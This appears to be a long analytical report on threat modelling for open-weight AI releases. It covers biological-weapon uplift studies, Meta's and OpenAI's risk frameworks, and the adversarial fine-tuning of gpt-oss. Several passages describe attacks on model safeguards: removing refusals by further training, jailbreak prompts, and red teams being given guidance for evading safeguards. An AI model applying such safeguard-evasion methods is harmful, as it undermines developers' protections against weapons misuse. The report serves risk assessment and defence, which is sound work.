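The main disagreement in debates about biological weapons is whether would-be attackers lack information or practical skill. A language model can supply information. But if attackers were never held back by a lack of information, better answers would only slightly improve their chance of success, like raising the success rate of one step from 90% to 99%.

#### The case for skill

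The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is the best-known advocate of the view that skill and organisation are the real limits. In her paper *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she drew on studies of past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, to argue that information and expertise were not enough to guarantee success, which also depended on intangible factors. In her later book of the same name, she used archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to conclude that bioweapons programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve the expected results, however much a government spends.

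Much of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by working alongside others. In the Soviet programme, for example, professional staff at production plants had detailed protocols from the original developers but could not make two of the weapons until those developers came to help. A chatbot's instructions might therefore not be enough for an amateur.

This history is strong evidence that information alone has often not been enough. It is weaker evidence about the smallest effort that could succeed, because governments were trying to produce weapons at scale, most of their programmes predate modern equipment, and their staff had no adviser that could answer questions at any hour.

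#### The challenge from RAND

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and scientists' past efforts to write down laboratory procedures. From these cases, they derive a list of what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put every item into words.

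They also held long conversations with three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about a test case in virology. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that someone can sometimes do without a mentor, but one success can't show how many people tried and failed, and it involved chemistry. The conversations show that models could give good instructions, but not that a novice could follow them, which is the point in dispute. Still, Brent and McKelvey identify a real weakness in the opposing argument. Some knowledge may look tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down, and a person or a model could still do so.

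Researchers at the Belfer Center, a Harvard policy institute, also think that models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience. Written tests offer some support for this view. According to Zhang, OpenAI found that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and solving laboratory problems. The best models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. But written tests only measure practical knowledge that people can express in writing, not whether someone has steady hands or notices that something has gone wrong.

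The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing models on five kinds of task, from assessing ideas to doing research autonomously. It cautions that information may not overcome practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory, so it recommends using its threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards. The five tasks cover most of the path to a weapon, so testers using the list are less likely to overlook a bottleneck, but it doesn't identify which step holds attackers back most.

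### Two experiments with novices

Two 2026 studies tested how much language models help novices with biology, and their results look contradictory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory and found no significant difference on the main measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions and computer tasks and found a large improvement.

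| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 10 people from non-scientific fields and 47 with technical backgrounds, all novices in biology |
| Assignment | Random, to the internet alone or the internet with models | The 10 alternated between having models and not having them; each of the 47 did one or the other |
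| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main measure | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of digital tasks |
| Without models | 6.6% (5 of 76) | About 5% |
| With models | 5.2% (4 of 77) | Over 17% |
| Estimated effect | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

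The two estimates use different scales. A risk ratio divides one group's success rate by the other's. An odds ratio does the same with the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and is always further from 1 than the risk ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but the novices' accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

#### The laboratory trial

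Hong and colleagues gave participants goals without instructions and let them work alone on harmless tasks that represent stages of making a virus. Those given access to AI could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The result leaves open whether the models made a difference. The confidence interval is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19% of people without models and 40% of those with them would finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

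Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

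Participants' own reports suggest that hands-on technique was a bottleneck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn a manual technique more easily by watching it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed a model would have helped.

#### The digital study

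Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge, problem-solving and coding, but not hands-on laboratory work. Participants with access to models could use several together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They did better than participants without models on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat human experts on most of the sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

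The exception was a long virology task, on which people without models scored 0.58 and people with them scored 0.53, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given all the participants the scientific paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. Finding the right source may have been the bottleneck. This explanation is tentative because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

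On many tasks, the models scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices using models scored 0.25. The novices there were limited by their ability to recognise and use a good answer. This could change even if the models don't improve, as people get used to working with them or as someone builds software that does more of the work.

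#### Why the results differ

The studies used models of the same generation, so progress in AI does not explain the difference. They measured different steps. Zhang and colleagues measured whether novices could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could get a physical result, which also takes technique, patience and time. If most novices fail at something other than finding answers, a model could more than triple their success at finding them and barely change the number who finish.

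That explanation fits the tacit-knowledge argument, but the studies do not prove it. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. It also left out some possible bottlenecks, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Neither study estimates how likely an attack is.

Both also describe models that are well over a year old, and the best open models have probably overtaken them. A developer could not cite the laboratory trial as evidence that publishing a model in late 2026 would be safe, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

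### When the bottleneck is wrong or moves

The main objection to bottleneck analysis is that experts may choose the wrong step. The Frontier Model Forum concedes this and notes that a model that fails a bottleneck test may still help attackers in ways nobody tested. A model may also help a little with every step. These gains compound, as in the damage formula of Murray and colleagues, but a test of any single step would show only a small improvement.

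In the laboratory trial, experts misjudged a bottleneck. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn the techniques from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without models managed it. Other tasks proved much harder than expected. One required participants to analyse genetic sequences and choose suitable materials, and the models often gave wrong answers. At least some of the difficulty therefore came from a lack of reliable information, so the bottlenecks do not divide neatly into information that models supply and skill that they cannot. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a separate survey had greatly overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them.

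Even a correctly identified bottleneck can move. In the four-step example, once a model raises the chance of success at the hardest step from 5% to 50%, that step is no harder than the third, so help with either now has the same effect. A test that still focused on the original step would miss half of the remaining danger from a model that improved both. Bottlenecks also move for reasons unrelated to a particular model, such as equipment getting cheaper, criminals starting to sell a service that attackers once had to perform themselves, or attackers combining two models that each lack an ability the other has.

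#### How proponents reply

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of questions about dangerous knowledge, responds to the objection that the main bottleneck in biology is materials and equipment rather than knowledge. It argues that these physical obstacles may weaken as laboratory work becomes automated and easier to outsource. Some knowledge also helps people get past the obstacles, and knowledge of more dangerous threats can increase the expected harm even if the obstacles remain.

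These are good reasons to keep testing knowledge, but they also weaken the case for relying on one bottleneck. If knowledge can help an attacker work around a shortage of equipment, a developer can't treat equipment as an independent barrier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) noted that researchers had no detailed models of how better access to information changes risk across the whole chain.

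Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes their costs, and propose continually updating the types of attack, the bottlenecks and the tests. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests leaving a margin for better techniques and setting a date for reassessment. Such updating works well for a closed service, because the company can add restrictions when a different step becomes the bottleneck, but a developer who has published the weights can apply the new analysis only to the next model.

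The fallback is to simulate a large part of the attack and measure how many people succeed with and without the model. This avoids having to guess which step is the bottleneck, because participants will fail at the steps that are actually hard. The laboratory trial came close to this and shows how much effort it takes. It ran for eight weeks with 153 participants, and its result was still too uncertain to rule out a doubling of success. A simulation also removes some obstacles that real attackers would face, since the organisers provide the goal, the laboratory and the materials.

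Developers of open models therefore have reason to prefer bottlenecks that will last as long as the weights stay in circulation. An argument that a model lacks some piece of knowledge can fail as soon as someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to a better source. Difficulty getting a restricted material may hold attackers back for longer, but this depends on the suppliers and authorities who control access, and the developer would have to check that they are likely to keep restricting it.

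## Building threat scenarios with experts and simulated attackers

An analyst must combine an attacker profile, a list of steps and a bottleneck into a threat scenario before using them in a release decision. The scenario describes how a type of attacker could use a model to cause a defined harm. Some scenarios come from records of past incidents, but many of the attacks that worry developers have never happened. For these, developers ask experts to work out how an attack could unfold, or have a red team act as the attacker.

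### Three meanings of "red teaming"

AI companies often use "red teaming" to mean probing a model for bad outputs. Testers write prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards, then report how often they succeed and what needs repair. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) mentions thousands of "scenarios" designed to find weaknesses, but these are test cases for safeguards and don't necessarily describe how someone could cause harm. This testing matters less for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

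A red team can also act as an attacker and plan a whole attack. The organisers give the team an aim, resources and a deadline, and the team works out how to achieve the aim. This produces scenarios because the team has to fill in every step between the attacker's starting position and the harm.

In military and intelligence work, red teaming often means challenging an organisation's own assumptions. A team might ask a developer why it believes that suppliers would refuse a suspicious order. This mainly produces criticism of an existing plan, though the critics may notice a scenario it left out. Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, can serve a similar purpose. A report by NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on an exercise held with the Munich Security Conference, where senior leaders from government, industry and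 civil society discussed risks at the intersection of AI and the life sciences.

When a developer says that experts red-teamed a model, the experts may have spent an afternoon asking it trick questions or weeks planning an attack. Only the planning would show how the model's answers could fit into a plan to cause harm.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes how a harm could happen, while a forecast estimates how likely it is. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) drew this distinction in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* when they wrote four scenarios for a RAND study. They wanted to examine a wide enough range of possibilities to reduce the chance of being badly wrong, not to predict which attacks would occur.

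A threat scenario leaves out how many people will attempt the attack, which affects how much harm a model's release could add. Suppose a model raises each amateur attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. If ten people a year try, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. If 1,000 people try, it rises from 10 to 20.

To turn a scenario into a forecast, an analyst needs estimates of the number of attackers and their chances of success, as in Murray and colleagues' damage formula. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining such estimates with measured uplift, or surveying experts and forecasters, but says there is no consensus on the method. Even without a probability, a scenario is useful because a developer can test whether a model would help someone carry it out and ask who could interrupt them.

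### How Meta builds and uses scenarios

Meta published the second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. The framework begins with the harms Meta wants to prevent, such as large-scale fraud, and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Meta chose this order because the harms stay much the same while models change quickly.

1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome. In this example, it is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams.
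2. It holds workshops with its own experts and, where relevant, outside ones, to look for new outcomes and new routes to them. For some kinds of risk, Meta says it has to include government officials because of their specific knowledge.
3. The experts describe threat scenarios. In the fraud scenario, criminals automate enough of their work to run scams on a much larger scale, for significantly less money or time than they would need without advanced AI.
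4. Meta lists the enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model would need to make the scenario possible. One is running tens of thousands of believable online accounts with little human help.
5. It evaluates the model for those abilities, usually before adding safeguards. The first tests are meant to show that an ability is absent. If the model does well on them, Meta moves to more realistic tests, which may include uplift studies and red teaming. Its bottleneck tests belong to this step.
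6. Two executives assign the model a risk threshold, which determines what Meta must do before deployment. Once safeguards are in place, staff assess the remaining risk, usually through another threat modeling exercise, and one of the two executives decides whether to approve the model.

#### The four criteria

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. One is plausibility, which requires that analysts can trace a causal route to the outcome and define at least one scenario they can simulate. The automated discovery of serious software flaws qualifies, because testers can ask a model to find and exploit flaws in real programs. Meta has also drafted a scenario in which AI directs swarms of drones to injure people, but leaves it out for now because methods for evaluating it are too immature. The framework's coverage therefore depends partly on what Meta can test. Meta also leaves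 out nuclear weapons for now, because it considers access to materials a stronger bottleneck than the expert information a model could provide.

An outcome must also be catastrophic, meaning its effects are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. All three of Meta's cyber outcomes involve large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Sexual images made without a person's consent presumably would not qualify, although Kapoor and colleagues found that open models add considerably to that harm.

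A net new outcome is one that people can't already cause with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Whether an outcome is net new depends on its scale, its cost and the type of attacker. For example, governments have made biological weapons without AI, so one of Meta's outcomes is the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Fraud qualifies only because AI could greatly increase its scale or reduce its cost.

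The last criterion is that the damage must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it immediately or cannot feasibly repair it. This rules out harms that build up slowly or that people can partly undo. Meta is still researching how staff might lose the ability to oversee AI as they come to depend on it, and a gradual loss would probably fail this criterion. Fraud is also a doubtful fit, because long scams take time and victims sometimes recover their money. Meta includes it anyway, which suggests that it applies the criterion flexibly.

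#### "Substantially contribute" and "uniquely enable"

Meta's thresholds depend on how much a model adds to a scenario. A model would "substantially contribute" if it were a material factor in the outcome, and "uniquely enable" the scenario if it were an essential controlling factor. If a criminal group needed an advanced model to carry out an attack, but any of three models would do, each could contribute substantially but none would uniquely enable the attack.

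Meta (2025) based the critical rating on that distinction in the first version of the framework, published in February 2025. It reserved the rating for uniquely enabling models, defined as those without which the scenario would not occur. The table compares the two versions.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and the risk cannot be mitigated. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and the risk cannot be mitigated. Develop only with sufficient safeguards. |
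| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Deploy. |
| Baseline for "net new" | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
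| Areas covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |

A developer using the 2025 definition could argue that its model was not critical because a rival's model would work just as well. That is harder to argue under the new standard, because a model can be a material factor even when alternatives exist. But the consequences sound milder, since "stop" and "do not release" have been replaced by permission to proceed with safeguards. The practical change may be smaller than it looks, because under the 2025 version, staff also had to reduce the risk of a high-rated model to moderate.

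Neither term has a numerical definition, so two assessors could disagree about whether a model is a material factor. Meta sets scores for some individual tests, but inferring a model's contribution from a score still requires judgement. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* confirms that a single scenario is enough for a high rating.

The new baseline also makes outcomes less likely to drop out of the framework as AI spreads. If the baseline counted AI models as existing tools, an outcome that an earlier open model had made possible would no longer be net new. However, Meta's uplift studies still include existing AI models among the resources available to the comparison group. An outcome could therefore remain in the framework while a particular model showed little uplift towards it, because other models already offered the same help.

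#### A stronger attacker for open weights

The framework covers both closed and open models. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who send prompts through a service and use the best available methods for bypassing safeguards. For an open model, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Before releasing a model's weights, Meta promises to train the model in the relevant dangerous fields to estimate the most such an attacker could get from it. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss.

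This assumption makes it hard to release a high-risk model with open weights. Before deploying such a model in biology, Meta requires evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. In one example test, at least 80% of answers must be refusals or otherwise safe, or at least 40% when testers use typical attack methods. A closed service can use refusals to meet that standard, but an open model would need safeguards that survive retraining.

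Meta's flagship models have so far provided little public test of this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company launched Muse Spark in April without releasing its weights. When Meta released version 1.3 months later, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Under the framework, a move from closed to open release is a reason to update a model's risk report.

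In August 2026, Meta did publish the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. The model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, says the framework did not strictly apply because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. Meta tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry but inferred its ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark, which had the same ratings.

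The inference is reasonable for models offered in the same way. But the framework requires a cyber assessment to include fine-tuning only for an open release or a service that allows fine-tuning. A closed model's rating may therefore not account for an attacker who fine-tunes the model, the most important threat for an open release. Muse Spark's greater ability provides some margin, but the card does not show whether that margin exceeds what an attacker could gain by retraining Glimmer.

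### Simulating a whole attack

A model may perform the individual steps of an attack well but be unable to combine them. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Muse Spark solved four of six hard or expert-level single tasks at least once. In longer scenarios, it gathered information competently and sometimes broke in, but it could not complete an attack from start to finish.

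The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "threat simulation" for tests that reproduce a large part of a scenario from end to end. Some of these tests compare people with and without a model, much as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did. Testers might also check whether an AI system working alone can find new flaws in a test environment and build a complete attack.

A simulation does not depend on experts picking the right bottleneck, but it costs much more than other tests. Developers may therefore start by comparing a new model's scores with those of a model they have already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, they can run bottleneck tests, and if no bottleneck remains, a simulation. The simulation's results can then help them interpret the cheaper tests. For example, if novices succeed with one model's help, developers can treat that model's score on a short test as a warning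 level for later models.

Testers can't make a real weapon or attack a real hospital, so simulations use harmless substitutes. Finding no effect may mean only that the study was too small or that a slightly different scenario would have produced one. The studies are also so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to representative models. Publishers of similar open models could share a result, but a developer whose model was clearly stronger than those tested could not rely on it.

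### RAND's study of attack planning

Mouton and colleagues ran one of the first large red-team experiments on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. They used models available in summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

The study used four short scenarios, called vignettes, each specifying the attackers' aims, the location, the target population and the available resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Twelve randomly assigned teams of three researchers played these roles, with three teams for each vignette. One team per vignette had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models.

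Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for an attack. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models well. They also supplied guidance on getting around the models' safeguards. Of three extra teams, all with access to a model, two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and the third knew language models well but lacked experience in operations and biology.

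#### Scoring and result

Four biology experts and four security experts judged the plans. They used a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws) for both biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

This is the geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a viability of 3, rather than the 5 that an ordinary average would give. The researchers chose it because an attack needs both parts to work.

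The plans written with a language model were not significantly more viable than those written without one. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly matched information already on the internet. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

#### Limits of the study

Only four teams worked without a model, so one unusually able member who raised a team's score by four points would have raised the group's average by a full point on the nine-point scale. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. They recommended using more teams and matching their skills more closely. The study also did not measure how far the models were from being useful, so readers cannot tell from it how long the result would hold.

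Walsh (2024) argued that RAND's experiment tested only planning, so RAND may have overstated its findings by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. A model might help someone carry out a plan even if it did not help write a better one. The teams could use the models only through a chat interface, so the study also did not simulate an attacker who retrains an open model.

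Novices in the two 2026 experiments made large gains on digital biology tasks, which weakens the idea that models offer little beyond an internet search. But neither those experiments nor Brent and McKelvey repeated the planning exercise.

### Weaknesses of scenarios

#### Vividness and probability

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes the exact story less likely. If a scenario contains ten details, each with an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who found each detail convincing might still think the whole scenario probable. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a type of attack because one detailed version is unlikely, when many other versions could lead to the same harm.

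Mouton and colleagues reply that red teaming should do more than produce "compelling narratives". They had experts score the plans and compared teams with and without access to a model, which is much better evidence than a striking chatbot answer. But the scores measured only whether a plan could work, and a reader could still mistake a high score for a high probability that someone would attempt the attack.

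Meta also argued in its 2025 framework that starting from outcomes keeps staff from attributing too much risk to a single ability. This is useful when a model knows a lot about a dangerous subject but would do little to help anyone cause harm. Developers would still need another way to estimate how often people would attempt the harm described in a scenario. They could reduce the confusion by publishing a probability range with each scenario, or by stating that they have no basis for one.

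#### Who takes part

A workshop's scenarios depend on what its participants know. Virologists might describe the laboratory work in detail but overlook how attackers would raise money, while former police officers might do the reverse. Meta invites outside experts only where it considers this appropriate. It acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop, and says it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

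Mouton and colleagues recommend including diverse experts and continually adding scenarios. They argue that real attacks have often differed from predicted ones, and that too much standardisation leads to defences that work only against a short list of threats. But they also suggest standardising the teams' skills, to make the effect of a model easier to detect.

These recommendations suit different tasks. Finding new scenarios requires people who think differently from one another, while measuring uplift requires teams that are as alike as possible apart from their access to the model. A developer could hold a workshop with varied participants to write the scenarios, then use closely matched teams to test them.

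#### Slow harms

Scenario exercises favour sudden events because a team can act out an attack in a few weeks, but not a decline in public trust over ten years. Meta builds this preference into its framework by requiring harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. It says that gradual and partly repairable harms are still serious, and that it handles them through other safety processes. It also argues that these criteria help keep the framework practical and based on evidence.

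That division of work is reasonable for a closed service, where a company can watch a harm develop and change the model. But nobody can recall open weights, so a slow harm that a company could repair in a closed service may be irremediable after an open release. That would be a reason to include it under Meta's own criterion.

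## How threat models have entered release decisions

Meta's framework describes what the company plans to do before it publishes a model's weights. The fullest public account of a developer doing this work comes from OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Two Chinese developers have since delayed or altered an open model because of its hacking ability, but have published much less of their reasoning.

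### OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss

Developers of open models had often estimated the danger by reporting how frequently the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that refusal rates describe only the version the developer publishes. An attacker can train the model to stop refusing, or to become better at something dangerous. The OpenAI team therefore trained gpt-oss-120b in both ways and measured the result.

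OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. On RAND's scale, that budget is at or above the limit for well-known criminal groups. The assumed attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit matters because someone who could would gain little from OpenAI's weights.

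In biology, OpenAI worries most about novices. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, it rates a model as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The threat model therefore involves two people, an expert who modifies the model and a novice who uses the modified version. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work on a larger scale.

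OpenAI's policy also covers models that could speed up AI research. The company left this category out of the adversarial training because gpt-oss was far from the High level in it, and further training seemed unlikely to change that.

#### Questions and comparison models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The answers could differ, since a model can be the most capable open model in biology and still fall short of the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues asked the second question about hacking as well as biology, and also asked how much capability could be gained from better elicitation methods.

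For the fixed threshold, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged to be below High. In biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading the model's safeguards. For the comparison with open models, OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 and added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during testing.

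OpenAI trained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI has not released either version.

#### Results in biology

The table shows how the fine-tuned model compared with experts. The expert scores come from OpenAI's two papers.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
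| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model could answer questions about biology well but was worse than experts at working out why a procedure had failed. OpenAI therefore argues that a novice who relied on the model would still get stuck when an experiment went wrong. OpenAI also notes that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory problems that require visual information.

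Wallace and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model, a near-final version of gpt-oss, was one point better than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on everything else. In the model card, which uses the released version, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead over other open models was mostly small. Kimi K2 did about as well on tacit knowledge, and DeepSeek R1 was slightly behind on published procedures. On the long written questions, the differences were within the margin of error. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its own tests and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

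The exception was the test with unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss did significantly better than competing open models even before the harmful training. OpenAI itself treats troubleshooting as the step where models still fall short, so an improvement there would matter most. All the models scored below the experts, but the result fits poorly with the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

#### Results in hacking

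Fine-tuning made almost no difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level competition challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without help. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon, which extra training in hacking did not fix.

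They also considered what an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably not want to risk it.

#### Outside review and the decision

OpenAI showed a draft of its method to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to SecureBio, and to the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. One change was to add the test with unpublished procedures, which became the main evidence that gpt-oss was ahead of other open models.

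OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after the harmful training. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI also considers its threat models and the available safeguards in such decisions.

### From "little better" to "release"

OpenAI applied the harmful training only to its own model. It tested the other open models as released, using prompts designed to get past refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from those models.

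Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. As a hypothetical example, suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 60 on a test and an unmodified rival scored 55, but the rival would have scored 58 after the same training. OpenAI would have measured a lead of five points, when the real difference between the two models' worst cases was two. If a five-point lead is small enough to justify release, so is a two-point lead, so correcting the comparison would not change the conclusion.

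Part of OpenAI's evidence lacks this protection. Wallace and colleagues compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without web browsing, to its unmodified rivals and found that on most tests another open model already did as well or nearly as well. That comparison could be wrong in either direction, because gpt-oss might gain more or less than its rivals from harmful training.

The team may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss itself. Their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. A well-funded attacker might do better, especially with methods that did not exist in 2025. Such an error would make the release look safer than it was, and nobody knows whether it is larger than the error in the other direction.

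#### What the comparison leaves out

Even an exact measurement of the difference in risk between a new model and existing open models would not be enough to justify a release, because the new model could match existing ones that are already dangerous. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since many small increases can add up. OpenAI did this by asking whether its model reached the High threshold, but how well that test measures absolute risk depends on where the threshold is set.

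Test scores also don't measure how many people can use a model. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on systems with 16 gigabytes. If a rival model with the same scores needed far more hardware, gpt-oss could add risk because attackers who couldn't run the rival could run gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

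The marginal risk result also depended on when OpenAI did the testing. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1 and found gpt-oss generally better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were then released, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The marginal risk fell because other companies had released stronger models, so a developer that waits for a rival to publish first will find this kind of test easier to pass.

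### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

OpenAI judged gpt-oss by the same High threshold that it uses for closed models. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, sets the threshold lower for open ones. To decide how much lower, a developer considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight. Once the weights are public, this could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer in any country.
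- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It includes attackers, but also human error and unexpected behaviour in versions that other people have modified.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes a harm possible, with special attention to bottlenecks. For an open model, this includes what further training could add.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because DNA suppliers screen their orders.

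A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge all four together instead of setting a separate test for each.

The argument for a lower threshold follows from the first two dimensions. The controls on a closed service stop some misuse, so its developer can tolerate a more capable model. In a hypothetical case where those controls stopped nine of every ten attempts, releasing the same model's weights would let ten times as many attempts proceed. Release also makes the model available to all four types of actor at once.

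The resilience dimension is the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues say that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. But people can download open weights anywhere, so a developer would have to decide whether to judge the release by well-prepared countries or by poorly prepared ones.

#### Green, yellow and red zones

The developer then places the model in one of three zones, which determine how it may release it.

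| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
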